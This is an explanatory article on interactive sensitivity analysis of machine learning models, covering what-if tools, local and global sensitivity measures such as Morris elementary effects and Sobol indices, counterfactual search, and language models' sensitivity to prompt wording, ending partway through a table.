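# Interactive sensitivity analysis of machine learning models

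## What users change in a model and what they watch

Interactive sensitivity analysis means changing something in a machine learning model, rerunning the model and watching what happens to its prediction. For example, a loan officer might wonder whether an applicant the model rejected would have got the loan with a higher income. The officer can find out without understanding the model's mathematics, by entering a higher income, rerunning the model and reading the new score.

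In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) worked through a case like this with open-source software they had built at Google. They loaded data on 500 people from a US census dataset and two models that predict whether a person earns $50,000 a year or more. They used a bank's loan decision to illustrate why someone might ask how a change in the inputs would affect such a prediction. For one person, the first model, a neural network, gave a score of 0.336, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. They changed only that person's capital gain, the profit from selling assets such as shares, from $3,411 to $20,000. The score rose to 0.991, which flipped the prediction.

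The tool displays the new score and the size and direction of the change. The second model, a simple linear classifier, put the same person in the high-income group before and after the edit. Someone who looked only at its yes-or-no answer would have seen no effect, even if the score had changed.

### What there is to change

Capital gain is an *input variable*, a value that the model receives from outside. In a text model, the input variables are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone who can run a model can change its input variables without access to its internals.

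A *learned parameter*, or weight, is a number that training sets and the network then uses for every input. According to Goodfire (2026), a network has anywhere from millions to trillions of parameters.

An *internal state*, or activation, is a value that the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes editing an activation by pausing the network once it has computed the value, overwriting the value, and resuming the run. Nanda also warns that parameters and activations can look alike because the computer stores both as arrays of numbers, though they are conceptually distinct. A rough way to tell them apart is to change the input, which can change the activations but doesn't change the learned parameters.

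A *component* is a part of the network that a user can single out, such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words). According to Nanda, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. A component has its own learned parameters and produces internal states whenever it runs, so "switching off a head" can mean either overwriting the head's output during a run or setting the parameters behind that output to zero.

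Then there are settings, which people also tend to call parameters. The best known is the sampling temperature of a language model. At each step the network produces a score for every possible next token, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a number by which the software divides the scores before the conversion. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12; at temperature 2 they are 0.73 and 0.27. The network computed exactly the same scores both times, so moving this slider reveals how the software picks from a prediction and nothing about how the network arrived at it. (In a longer text the drawn token becomes part of the next input, and from that point the network's own computation can differ too.)

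The cut-off in the loan case is the same kind of setting. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would have approved the applicant, whose score was 0.336, without changing that score. Other settings, such as the number of layers, are part of the network's design, and changing one generally means training a new model.

### Attention

Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and refine it layer by layer. Attention lets one word affect what the network computes at another. *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) describes attention as a weighted average over the positions in the text. The weights in that average, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to 1.

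The shares come from the text itself. The network multiplies the vector at each position by one learned matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key". It then compares a query with a key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which yields a raw attention score for that pair of positions. Softmax turns the raw scores *a* into attention weights *α*:

α_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_n))

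The reason for having two matrices is easiest to see by leaving them out, which is how *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) builds up the mechanism. If the network compared the initial word vectors directly, those vectors alone would settle the attention weights and training would have nothing to adjust. One learned matrix in both roles fixes that, but the raw score between two words would then be the same in both directions. Turner gives an example of why that could be a drawback: "caulking iron" should have a strong link to "tool", because it is one, while "tool" should have only a weak link to "caulking iron". (Turner adds that he knows of no experimental evidence for the benefit of separate matrices.)

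An attention weight is an internal state that the network recomputes for each input. Training instead fixes the query and key matrices, which Turner calls "the only parameters" of this basic mechanism. Nanda accordingly classes an attention weight as a "scalar activation".

Much of the literature calls attention weights parameters, although the network computes them anew for each text. The two are easy to confuse because "weight" is also the everyday name for a learned parameter. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of what-if analysis, lists attention weights among "model parameters", next to biases and kernels, which are learned. The distinction matters for what an edit can prove, because changing an attention weight affects one run on one text, whereas changing a query matrix affects every text the network processes.

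### A toy classifier

A very small model that classifies the sentiment of short film reviews illustrates these distinctions. Its input is "not good film". The model has a learned value for each word, negative for words that suggest a bad review and positive for words that suggest a good one. It multiplies each value by the word's attention weight and adds the results.

| Word | Attention weight | Learned value | Product |
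|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| good | 0.4 | +2 | +0.8 |
| film | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is −0.4. The classifier multiplies it by 5 to get a score of −2, then converts the score to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). The probability of "positive" is 0.12, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier predicts "negative". The 5 only spreads the scores out; multiplying each word value by 5 instead would give the same model.

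The classifier also computes its attention weights, using a learned score for each word. For example, the scores might be 0.69 for "not", 0.69 for "good" and 0 for "film". Their exponentials are 2, 2 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the review is changed to "good film", the exponentials are 2 and 1 and the total is 3, so the attention weight of "good" rises from 0.4 to 0.67 even though no learned number has changed.

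Sun and Lu (2020) analysed this design, apart from the 5, in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*. They separate a word's attention score, which in their simplest model is the same wherever the word appears, from its attention weight, which is relative to the other words in the sentence. From the updates made during training, they worked out that words which occur mainly in texts with one label should drift towards large positive or negative values, while neutral words stay near zero. Words with a strong leaning should also end up with higher attention scores than neutral ones, but only if a scaling factor in the score formula is neither too large nor too small. The toy numbers follow that pattern, since "film", which has no leaning, gets the smallest share.

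More recent work supports the part about word values. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved that in a similar one-layer model, a single training step shifts each word's vector in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. They saw much the same in a fully trained two-layer model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Their proof that attention goes on to select the informative words needs the stronger assumption that each text contains exactly one such word and that all the others are neutral. "Not good film" doesn't meet this assumption, because "not" and "good" are both informative.

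So the value of −3 for "not" means something like "this word appears more often in bad reviews". The toy classifier can't handle negation. If "bad" also had a negative value, the classifier would predict "negative" even more confidently for "not bad film". In a full transformer, "not" can change what the network computes at the position of "good", but here each word contributes the same learned value regardless of the words next to it. This limits the classifier, but it also lets anyone check the effect of any edit with a pocket calculator.

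In the terms above, the three words are the input variables. The attention weights and the score of −2 are internal states, and the word values and attention scores are learned parameters. The attention step as a whole is a component, and the cut-off is a setting.

### Perturb, rerun, and other loops

A *perturbation* is any deliberate change to an input variable, an internal state or a learned parameter. Gathani and colleagues describe the basic loop as two steps, "perturb" by the user and "rerun" by the system. Their grammar of what-if analysis, PRAXA, is a small set of building blocks from which they can reconstruct what existing systems do.

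They derived it from published papers. A keyword search of visualization and human–computer interaction venues for 2014 to 2024 returned 612 papers, which screening cut to 125. Reference lists supplied another 16, for a corpus of 141. They set aside seven surveys and coded the remaining 134, spending one and a half to two hours on each. Much of the variety was in terminology. For example, "sensitivity analysis", "perturbation-driven exploration" and "forward mapping" all meant making a perturbation and rerunning the model.

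Changing input variables was by far the most common of the grammar's five patterns, appearing in 66 of the 134 papers (49.25%). Changing model parameters appeared in 25 papers (18.66%). A paper could fit more than one pattern, so the five shares add up to more than 100%.

The 18.66% includes both changes to a model's internal states and changes closer to settings, so it doesn't show how many systems let users edit what a network has learned. One example is NLIZE, a 2018 tool whose users change internal states by shifting attention between words. Gathani and colleagues also count as a model parameter a scaling factor that users vary in principal component analysis, a method for compressing data into fewer dimensions, though this is closer to a setting. Researchers who edit the internal states of language models usually do it in code and publish at machine learning conferences, which the search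 did not cover. The percentages are therefore shares of published interactive systems and a poor guide to how often people make each kind of change.

In goal seeking (23 papers, 17.16%), the user states the result they want, perhaps with limits on what may change, and the system searches for inputs that produce it. In the census case, a user perturbing the inputs asks what the score would be with a capital gain of $20,000, while a user seeking a goal asks which capital gain would raise the score to 0.5. Looking for the smallest change that flips a prediction, often called counterfactual reasoning, is a special case. A patient user could get a similar answer by perturbing and rerunning many times, so much of the difference is whether the user or the system does the searching. Gathani and colleagues measure the distance between types of analysis by counting the building blocks that change.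 Going from input changes to parameter changes swaps one block, the target of the perturbation. Going from input changes to goal seeking takes three, because the user's action and the system's response both change and the user has to supply an objective.

Some systems retrain the model in response to user input. In a ranking of cars, for example, the user can specify that price should count for more than mileage, and the system then fits a new model, which makes the next prediction. Perturbing and rerunning, by contrast, keeps the existing model and changes only what the user edited.

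Most of the systems in the corpus support a single step, in which the user takes one action and gets one response. An applicant might find a set of figures that would win approval, then want to know whether small changes to them would alter the decision. This requires goal seeking followed by perturbation, but none of the systems offers the two as one connected process, so the user has to copy the numbers across by hand. Gathani and colleagues suggest that single steps dominate partly because they are easier to build and to test in a controlled study. They also hold that people routinely chain steps in practice. That is plausible, but the corpus covers what systems offer, and Gathani and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the chains they propose match what analysts need.

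Language models can now write an interface for a what-if question, which should make interactive sensitivity analysis available to people who can't program. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, built a benchmark of 405 such questions and tried three language models on a sample of them. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the attempts produced no working interface. The working interfaces left out or misrepresented the question's objective in up to 77.5% of applicable cases, and its constraints in up to 58.2%. These errors are more worrying than the failures because the sliders and charts still worked normally, and finding the mistakes required reading the code line by line. Errors were easier to find when the language model first wrote a short formal specification of the analysis.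 Of these specifications, 52.42% were correct at the first attempt and 80.42% after targeted repairs.

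## How sensitivity is measured

When a user edits an input and reruns the model, the difference between the old and new predictions is often a sufficient measure of sensitivity. But sensitivity to income, for example, can also mean how the prediction responds to very small changes in income, or how much it varies over the whole range of incomes. A model can be highly sensitive in one of these senses and not at all in another.

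In the formulas below, f is the model, x is its current setting, and x_i is one *factor*, meaning any number in that setting someone might change.

The *derivative* is the slope of the output at the current setting, when x_i changes by a tiny amount h and everything else stays where it is:

∂f/∂x_i = [f(x with x_i + h) − f(x)] / h, as h shrinks towards 0

The *finite difference* is the change in the output after a real edit of size Δ:

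f(x with x_i + Δ) − f(x)

The *share of output variance* has no single starting point. All the factors vary at random over chosen ranges, which makes the output Y vary too, and the formula gives the part of Y's variance that goes with factor i:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the output averaged over all the other factors, with factor i fixed at a given value. If that average hardly changes as factor i varies, S_i is close to 0.

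The derivative and the finite difference measure *local sensitivity*, the response to changes around one setting. The share of variance measures *global sensitivity*, the response across a factor's whole range while the other factors also vary.

### Slope and actual change

The toy classifier gives "not good film" a 0.12 probability of being positive, and its learned value for "not" is −3. Someone could set that value to 0 to find out how much it matters.

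The classifier multiplies the value of "not" by an attention weight of 0.4 and then by 5, so each unit adds 2 to the score. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, which gives 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.105. The probability therefore rises by about 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 per unit at the current value. At that rate, the estimated rise from changing the value from −3 to 0 is 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. The actual rise is 0.86, because the score goes from −2 to 4 and the probability from 0.12 to 0.98.

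| New value of "not" | Probability predicted from the slope | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| −6 | −0.51 | 0.0003 |

The slope is almost exactly right for a tiny edit, but for an edit of three units downwards it predicts a negative probability. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and a value of −3 puts the classifier on the lower bend, just before the steep part. At 0, the slope is only 0.035 per unit, so it underestimates the effect of going back to −3. It predicts that the probability would fall by 0.11, when it would actually fall by 0.86.

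If the output is the score instead of the probability, it rises by exactly 2 per unit, so the slope correctly predicts a change of 6 over 3 units. The same model can therefore count as linear or nonlinear depending on which output an interface displays.

Slopes remain popular because they take little computation. A single backward pass through a neural network yields the slope for every factor, whereas finite differences take at least one extra run per factor. For this reason, researchers also use slopes to estimate the effects of removing components. However, slopes depend on units. In the census case, raising capital gain by $16,589 raised the score by 0.655, an average of 0.00004 per dollar or 0.04 per thousand dollars. Compared with age in years, capital gain could look negligible when measured in dollars and important when measured in thousands of dollars. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*,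 part of the documentation for a statistics package, warns that a change of scale can easily reverse a ranking based on derivatives.

### One factor at a time

For most people outside the specialist field, sensitivity analysis just means changing one factor while the others stay fixed, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on valuing investments. The analyst runs the model with every factor at its baseline value, then moves one factor to its minimum and its maximum, recording the output each time, and resets it before moving the next. With d factors, this takes 2d + 1 runs. The usual display is a tornado diagram, a bar chart of how far each factor moved the output.

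*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons why modellers keep changing one factor at a time. Any change in the output must come from the factor that moved. Models crash less often when fewer factors move, and modellers tend to trust their baseline and don't want to stray far from it. They may also avoid varying everything at once because the possible outcomes could run from large losses to large gains, which the client may not want to hear.

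The design can miss an *interaction*, which occurs when the effect of changing two factors together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let f = x₁ × x₂, with both factors ranging from −1 to 1 and a baseline of (0, 0). Moving x₁ to 1 or −1 while x₂ stays at 0 gives 0, and the same goes for moving x₂. All five runs, including the baseline, return 0, so the tornado diagram has no bars. Both derivatives at the baseline are also 0. Yet f is 1 at two corners of the square and −1 at the other two.

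If the baseline is (1, 1), changing only x₁ to −1 changes the output from 1 to −1. Changing one input at a time can therefore reveal that x₁ matters, provided the analysis starts from a suitable baseline.

### Elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a method that keeps the single-factor moves but repeats them from many random starting points. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, set it out as follows. From each starting point, the analyst computes an *elementary effect* for each factor:

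EE_i = [f(x with x_i + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The method then summarises each factor by two numbers. The mean of the absolute elementary effects, μ*, measures how much the factor influences the output. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much that influence depends on the starting point. A σ close to 0 suggests a straight-line effect. A large σ means that the response is curved or that the factor interacts with others, but the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

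In the product example, the elementary effect of x₁ is [(x₁ + Δ)x₂ − x₁x₂] / Δ, which equals x₂. It is 0 at the origin and between −1 and 1 elsewhere. When starting points are spread evenly over the square, the positive and negative effects average to 0, which is why the method uses absolute values. For each factor, the mean absolute effect is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the signed effects is 0.58, so the method identifies both factors as influential and both effects as dependent on the starting point.

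Iooss and Lemaître tried the method on a simplified flood model with eight inputs, such as the river's flow rate and the height of a dyke. Five repetitions took 5 × (8 + 1) = 45 runs. Three inputs had no influence on either of the model's two outputs, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them at their nominal values for the rest of the analysis. For the first output, how far the river overtops the dyke, σ was far below μ* and the model behaved almost linearly. For the second, the cost associated with the dyke, σ and μ* were similar for the main inputs, which suggests nonlinear effects or interactions. The results depended on the choice of output, as they did with the score and the probability in the toy classifier.

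### Sobol indices

Morris's method ranks factors but doesn't divide up the variance. For that, analysts use indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The *first-order index* is the share S_i defined above. The *total index* also includes every interaction that the factor takes part in:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all factors except i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other factor has a known value and only factor i still varies.

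If both factors in the earlier example, f = x₁ × x₂, are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The output then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

For the first-order index of x₁, hold x₁ at some value and average the output over x₂. The result is x₁ × 0 = 0 whatever the value of x₁. An average that never moves has no variance, so S₁ = 0. (A partial dependence curve, which plots this average, would be flat.)

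When x₂ is fixed and x₁ varies, the output has a variance of x₂²/3. Averaging that over x₂ gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Dividing by the output variance, which is also 1/9, gives a total index of S_T1 = 1.

The results for x₂ are the same. Both first-order indices are 0 because neither factor has an effect on average, and both total indices are 1 because all the variance comes from the interaction between them. Total indices can therefore add up to more than 1. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) uses the total index to decide whether a factor can be fixed at a constant. An analyst who relied on the first-order index instead would fix both x₁ and x₂, and the model would then always return the same number.

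These results depend on the ranges of the factors. If both factors run from 0 to 1, the first-order indices rise to 3/7 (0.43) and the total indices fall to 4/7 (0.57), although the formula for f is the same. Saltelli and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage, since more of the uncertainty should be attributed to a factor that can vary more. But someone has to choose the ranges. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that local methods don't require this choice but provide information about only one location.

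The total index, like Morris's μ*, can be computed entirely from single-factor edits. *Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) gives an identity that shows how. One runs the model at a random setting, then redraws factor i alone and runs it again. Half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over many random settings and divided by the variance of the output, is the total index of factor i. The index detects interactions because the edits start from many different settings.

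Estimating Sobol indices takes many model runs. Iooss and Lemaître put the number at perhaps 10,000 runs for one factor's index with an uncertainty of 10%. A small classifier can complete that many quickly, but a slow simulation would take a long time. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) instead uses Morris's method on a complex model of blood flow, citing earlier work in which its rankings agreed well with total Sobol indices.

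### The ball in the cube

Saltelli and Annoni offered a general argument against one-at-a-time designs in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). The possible settings of three factors can be represented as a cube with sides of length 1 and the baseline at its centre. Moving one factor by ½ in either direction leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the points the design visits lie inside or on the largest ball that fits in the cube, and this ball fills about half the cube's volume.

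With more factors, the ball's share collapses. In d dimensions it is

π^(d/2) / [2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For d = 10 the share is about 0.0025, or 0.25%, which leaves 99.75% of the cube outside the ball. Even that flatters the design. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the figure a very generous upper bound, because the design explores only a cross of lines inside the ball. Ten factors at low and high values have 1,024 corners, and a one-at-a-time design visits none of them.

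The argument shows how little of the space the design reaches, but the size of the resulting error depends on the model. If the model is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and a cross of lines is enough, as Saltelli and colleagues agree. A global design also has a finite number of points, so it doesn't fill the cube either. But in ten dimensions, about 99.75% of uniformly random points land outside the ball, where the cross would miss any unexpected behavior.

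Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42% moved one factor at a time. Of the models, 7% were clearly linear, 61% were clearly nonlinear, and the rest were uncertain. The review doesn't show how many of the one-at-a-time analyses reached a wrong conclusion, because checking would have required redoing them.

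Local analysis did reasonably well in at least one case. *Global sensitivity analysis informed model reduction and selection* (2020) compares local and global analysis on a model of how the body responds to the Valsalva maneuver, a forced breath against a closed airway. The parameter rankings were similar overall, probably because the nominal values were calculated beforehand, which gave the local analysis a reasonable baseline.

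### Local questions and sliders

A rejected loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision is asking a local question, because it concerns one person whose income and debts are known. A global index would average over people with other incomes and debts, and could be high for a factor that makes no difference in this case. Looking beyond the baseline makes sense in a climate or engineering model, where the baseline is often a guess at quantities nobody knows exactly. The applicant also needs to know where the decision flips, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that a single index doesn't show whether a response rises steadily or jumps at a threshold.

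This defence justifies starting from one setting, but not moving one factor at a time, because people's circumstances often change together. In the toy classifier, the effects of separate changes don't add up to their joint effect. Setting the value of "not" to 0 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.98, while setting the value of "good" to 0 instead lowers it to 0.002. Adding the two changes predicts a probability of 0.87 after both edits, but the actual probability is 0.50. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide for modellers, warns that local analysis underestimates factors that interact, but here adding the separate effects overstates the joint effect.

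An interface with one slider per variable makes one-at-a-time analysis the easiest kind to do. Each slider moves the input along a straight line through the current setting. If moving a slider doesn't change the output, its variable has no effect along that line, but it may still matter a great deal once another slider has moved. In the product example, a user who starts at (0, 0) and resets each slider before trying the next would conclude that neither variable matters, but would discover the interaction immediately by leaving the first slider at 1 and then moving the second. It therefore helps to let edits accumulate until the user resets them, and to let the user start from several real cases instead of one average case.

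The interface can also check for interactions automatically. After the user has moved several sliders, the software can rerun the model with only one slider moved from its old setting, and again with only that slider put back, repeating this for each slider. In the product example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), moving either slider alone adds 0, but putting either one back removes the whole effect of 1, because the two inputs interact. For ten sliders this takes 22 runs, including the old and new settings, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Borgonovo and Plischke's review *Sensitivity analysis* lists decompositions of this type, called finite change sensitivity indices, among the local methods.

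### Machine learning interpretation as sensitivity analysis

Most of these methods come from engineering and environmental modelling. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting a machine learning model is also a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. One turns data and training settings into a model, another turns training settings into an estimate of the model's error, and another turns a model and some data into an explanation. On this view, every interpretation method measures how the output of one of these functions responds to its inputs. A method built for one function could then work on another, and researchers have used the same techniques to study both input variables and training settings.

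Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the decomposition behind Sobol indices goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948, and that machine learning researchers later redeveloped parts of it under other names, often without knowing the earlier literature. They also think that sensitivity analysis, the older field, has better habits. Its practitioners commonly screen many factors with a method that needs few model runs, such as Morris's, before computing Sobol indices, which need many more. They also decide in advance whether they want to find the most important factors or the ones they can safely fix, and choose an index to match. In machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods often can't be compared.

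How informative the claim is depends on how sensitivity analysis is defined. Scholbeck and colleagues define it as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, which is broad enough to make the claim nearly true by definition. Saltelli and colleagues define it as dividing the uncertainty in an output among its sources, and they excluded papers that varied just one factor. By their standard, the census edit wouldn't count as sensitivity analysis because it changed only capital gain. The broader definition suits interactive tools better, but it includes analyses that don't meet the narrower field's standards.

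Global designs that vary inputs independently also pose a technical problem for machine learning models. The inputs in the training data are usually related, so these designs require predictions for cases unlike any in training. A simulation built from physical laws, by contrast, can often reasonably be run at any combination of inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues see some merit in the view that such predictions still accurately show what the model does, but they question the value of explaining a model where it reflects nothing in the world. One remedy they mention is to compute elementary effects or derivatives only where the training data are dense.

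### SAInT

*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, a program that combines global and local analysis in one interface and requires no programming. The user picks the input variables and trains several models, and the program selects the one with the lowest error. It then estimates first-order and total Sobol indices for that model and plots them side by side for each variable. A large gap between a variable's two indices suggests that it interacts with others. Clicking on a case brings up a local explanation from either LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around that case, or SHAP, which divides the prediction among the input variables by a rule from game theory. The global analysis of a file of 100,000 cases took 0.9 seconds on a cheap laptop.

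Schuler demonstrates the program on data about 891 passengers of the *Titanic*, with a model that predicts who survived. Passenger class and sex had the most weight in the local explanations for two passengers, a 19-year-old man in third class who died and a 17-year-old woman in first class who lived. Globally, the most influential variables were passenger class, age, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. Fare and the number of parents or children aboard contributed little, so Schuler dropped them and trained a new model. Users of SAInT act on the global result in this way, by choosing different input variables and retraining.

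Sex was near the top in both local explanations but among the weaker variables in the global plot. Two passengers are too few to show which result is more typical, but the program's encoding of the data may partly explain the difference. It turns sex into two columns, one for female and one for male, and a global method that varies the columns independently would create passengers who are both or neither. Schuler also warns that strongly correlated inputs split the measured sensitivity between them and dilute the result, and these two columns are perfectly negatively correlated.

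## Changing the input

Tables are the easiest inputs to edit, because every column has a name and a range of sensible values. In the What-If Tool, the program behind the census example, each person in the data appears as a dot. Clicking a dot opens a list of that person's values alongside the model's score. The user can change, add or delete a value and rerun the model. To compare several small changes, the user can duplicate the person's record first and edit the copies.

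### Curves for one person and for everyone

A single edit gives the prediction at one new value. To cover a whole range, the software can repeat the edit with many values and plot the results. For person i and input variable j, this plot is the *individual conditional expectation* curve:

ICE_i(v) = f(x_i with variable j set to v)

Everything else about the person stays the same. The *partial dependence* curve is the average of these curves over all n people in the data:

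PD(v) = [ICE_1(v) + … + ICE_n(v)] / n

(Wexler and colleagues call both of them partial dependence plots and add "global" for the average.)

Averaging can hide an effect. In the earlier model f = x₁ × x₂, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, although the individual curve slopes upwards in a case where x₂ is 0.5 and downwards in a case where x₂ is −0.5.

Flat individual curves are better evidence that a model ignores a variable. A researcher at a large technology company loaded a production model and 2,000 cases into the What-If Tool. A variable the researcher had expected to matter a lot had a flat curve in every case they looked at. A previously unnoticed bug had kept the variable from reaching the deployed model.

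Curves can also show patterns that a single edit misses. In the census example, increasing capital gain raised the neural network's score, but the network's curve shows that more capital gain doesn't always help. The score is low for small gains and higher for both large gains and no gain at all, and about 90% of the people in the data have no gain. By default, the tool computes each curve at only ten evenly spaced values. Capital gains run up to about $100,000, so these values are about $11,000 apart, and the curve could miss a dip at a few thousand dollars. Users can avoid this by setting a narrower range.

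Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Ng presented in 2016, also combines partial dependence curves with an editor that lets users change the values of a single case and see how the prediction changes. According to Wexler and colleagues, Prospector relies on the input variables being independent, whereas the What-If Tool lets users examine several correlated variables together. The What-If Tool's editor and subgroup charts do allow this, but its partial dependence curves still vary one variable and hold the rest fixed, so they can include combinations of values that no real person has. The next section discusses this problem.

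### Edits that the software finds

In all these cases, the new value comes from the user or a fixed grid. A counterfactual search starts from the desired prediction instead. The What-If Tool searches the loaded data for the most similar person who got the opposite prediction. To measure similarity, it divides the difference between the two people on each numeric variable by that variable's standard deviation. For each categorical variable, the distance is 0 if the values match, and otherwise the probability that two random people in the data share a value for that variable. By default, the tool adds up these distances.

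The person in the census example had a capital gain of $3,411. The nearest person with a positive prediction was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had no capital gain. Because this second person is real, the combination of values is at least possible. However, the two people differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference flipped the prediction. To find out, the user has to go back to editing one person's values by hand.

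A search can turn up variables that the user wouldn't have thought to edit. A group of MIT students trained a linear classifier on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. They expected age, gender and race to matter and hadn't planned to look closely at the officer's ID. But for many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input.

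The distance measure probably helped the officer's ID to stand out. If 1,000 officers each made the same number of stops, two random records would share an officer with a probability of 0.001, so a change of officer would add only 0.001 to the distance. A change between two equally common genders would add 0.5. The search therefore favours records that differ in a variable with many values. The predictions do still flip, but how often a variable appears in the nearest counterfactuals is a poor measure of its importance.

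### Changing words

*i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021), a framework for querying neural networks interactively, lists three kinds of what-if edit. Users can nullify part of the input by replacing it with a neutral baseline, substitute part of another input for it, or transform it, for example by rotating an image. In text, people mostly delete words or swap them for others.

Deleting "not" from "not good film" raises the toy classifier's probability of a positive review from 0.12 to 0.999. This is a slightly larger increase than setting the learned value of "not" to 0 produced, because "good" now also gets a larger share of the attention. Such a large change from deleting one short word is correct here, because "good film" is a positive review. Swapping "good" for "bad" instead gives "not bad film", which is mildly positive, but the classifier's prediction wrongly stays the same,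 as noted earlier.

In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the prediction should change. Anyone who uses a word edit as a test therefore has to decide beforehand what the right answer to the edited text is. In *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), one language model rewords benchmark problems, and another discards any rewording that no longer has the original answer. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days", which is 192 hours.

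### Changing the wording of a prompt

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing a prompt's format often changed the accuracy of a model's answers, even when the prompt's meaning stayed the same. They varied only the formatting of prompts for 53 tasks, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label. For each task they measured the *spread*, the accuracy with the best format minus that with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across ten random formats, and differences reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. The sensitivity remained in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

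Their main scoring method counted an answer as correct if the model assigned the right option a higher probability than the other valid options, regardless of what the model would have written. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argued that this kind of scoring caused much of the reported sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Where they could, they scored the results twice, once with the usual automatic rules and once with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

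On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Model rankings also became more stable. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. Human graders largely agreed with the judge, which suggests that lenient grading was not hiding real errors. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a judge.

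This reply is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. The human graders marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a harder benchmark, the figure was 48%. The average can stay the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but that doesn't help a user with only one question.

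*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording. This narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores on open models with up to 120 billion parameters, which suggests that phrasing accounted for part of the gaps. When a language model judges the answers, its own prompt can also be phrased in different ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats this wording as a further source of variation, including whether the prompt begins "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge".

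A task that needs no judge avoids both problems. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer short questions in an exact number of words, and a program counted the words. Nine models had the following average rates of compliance with four versions of the same rule:

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
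| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

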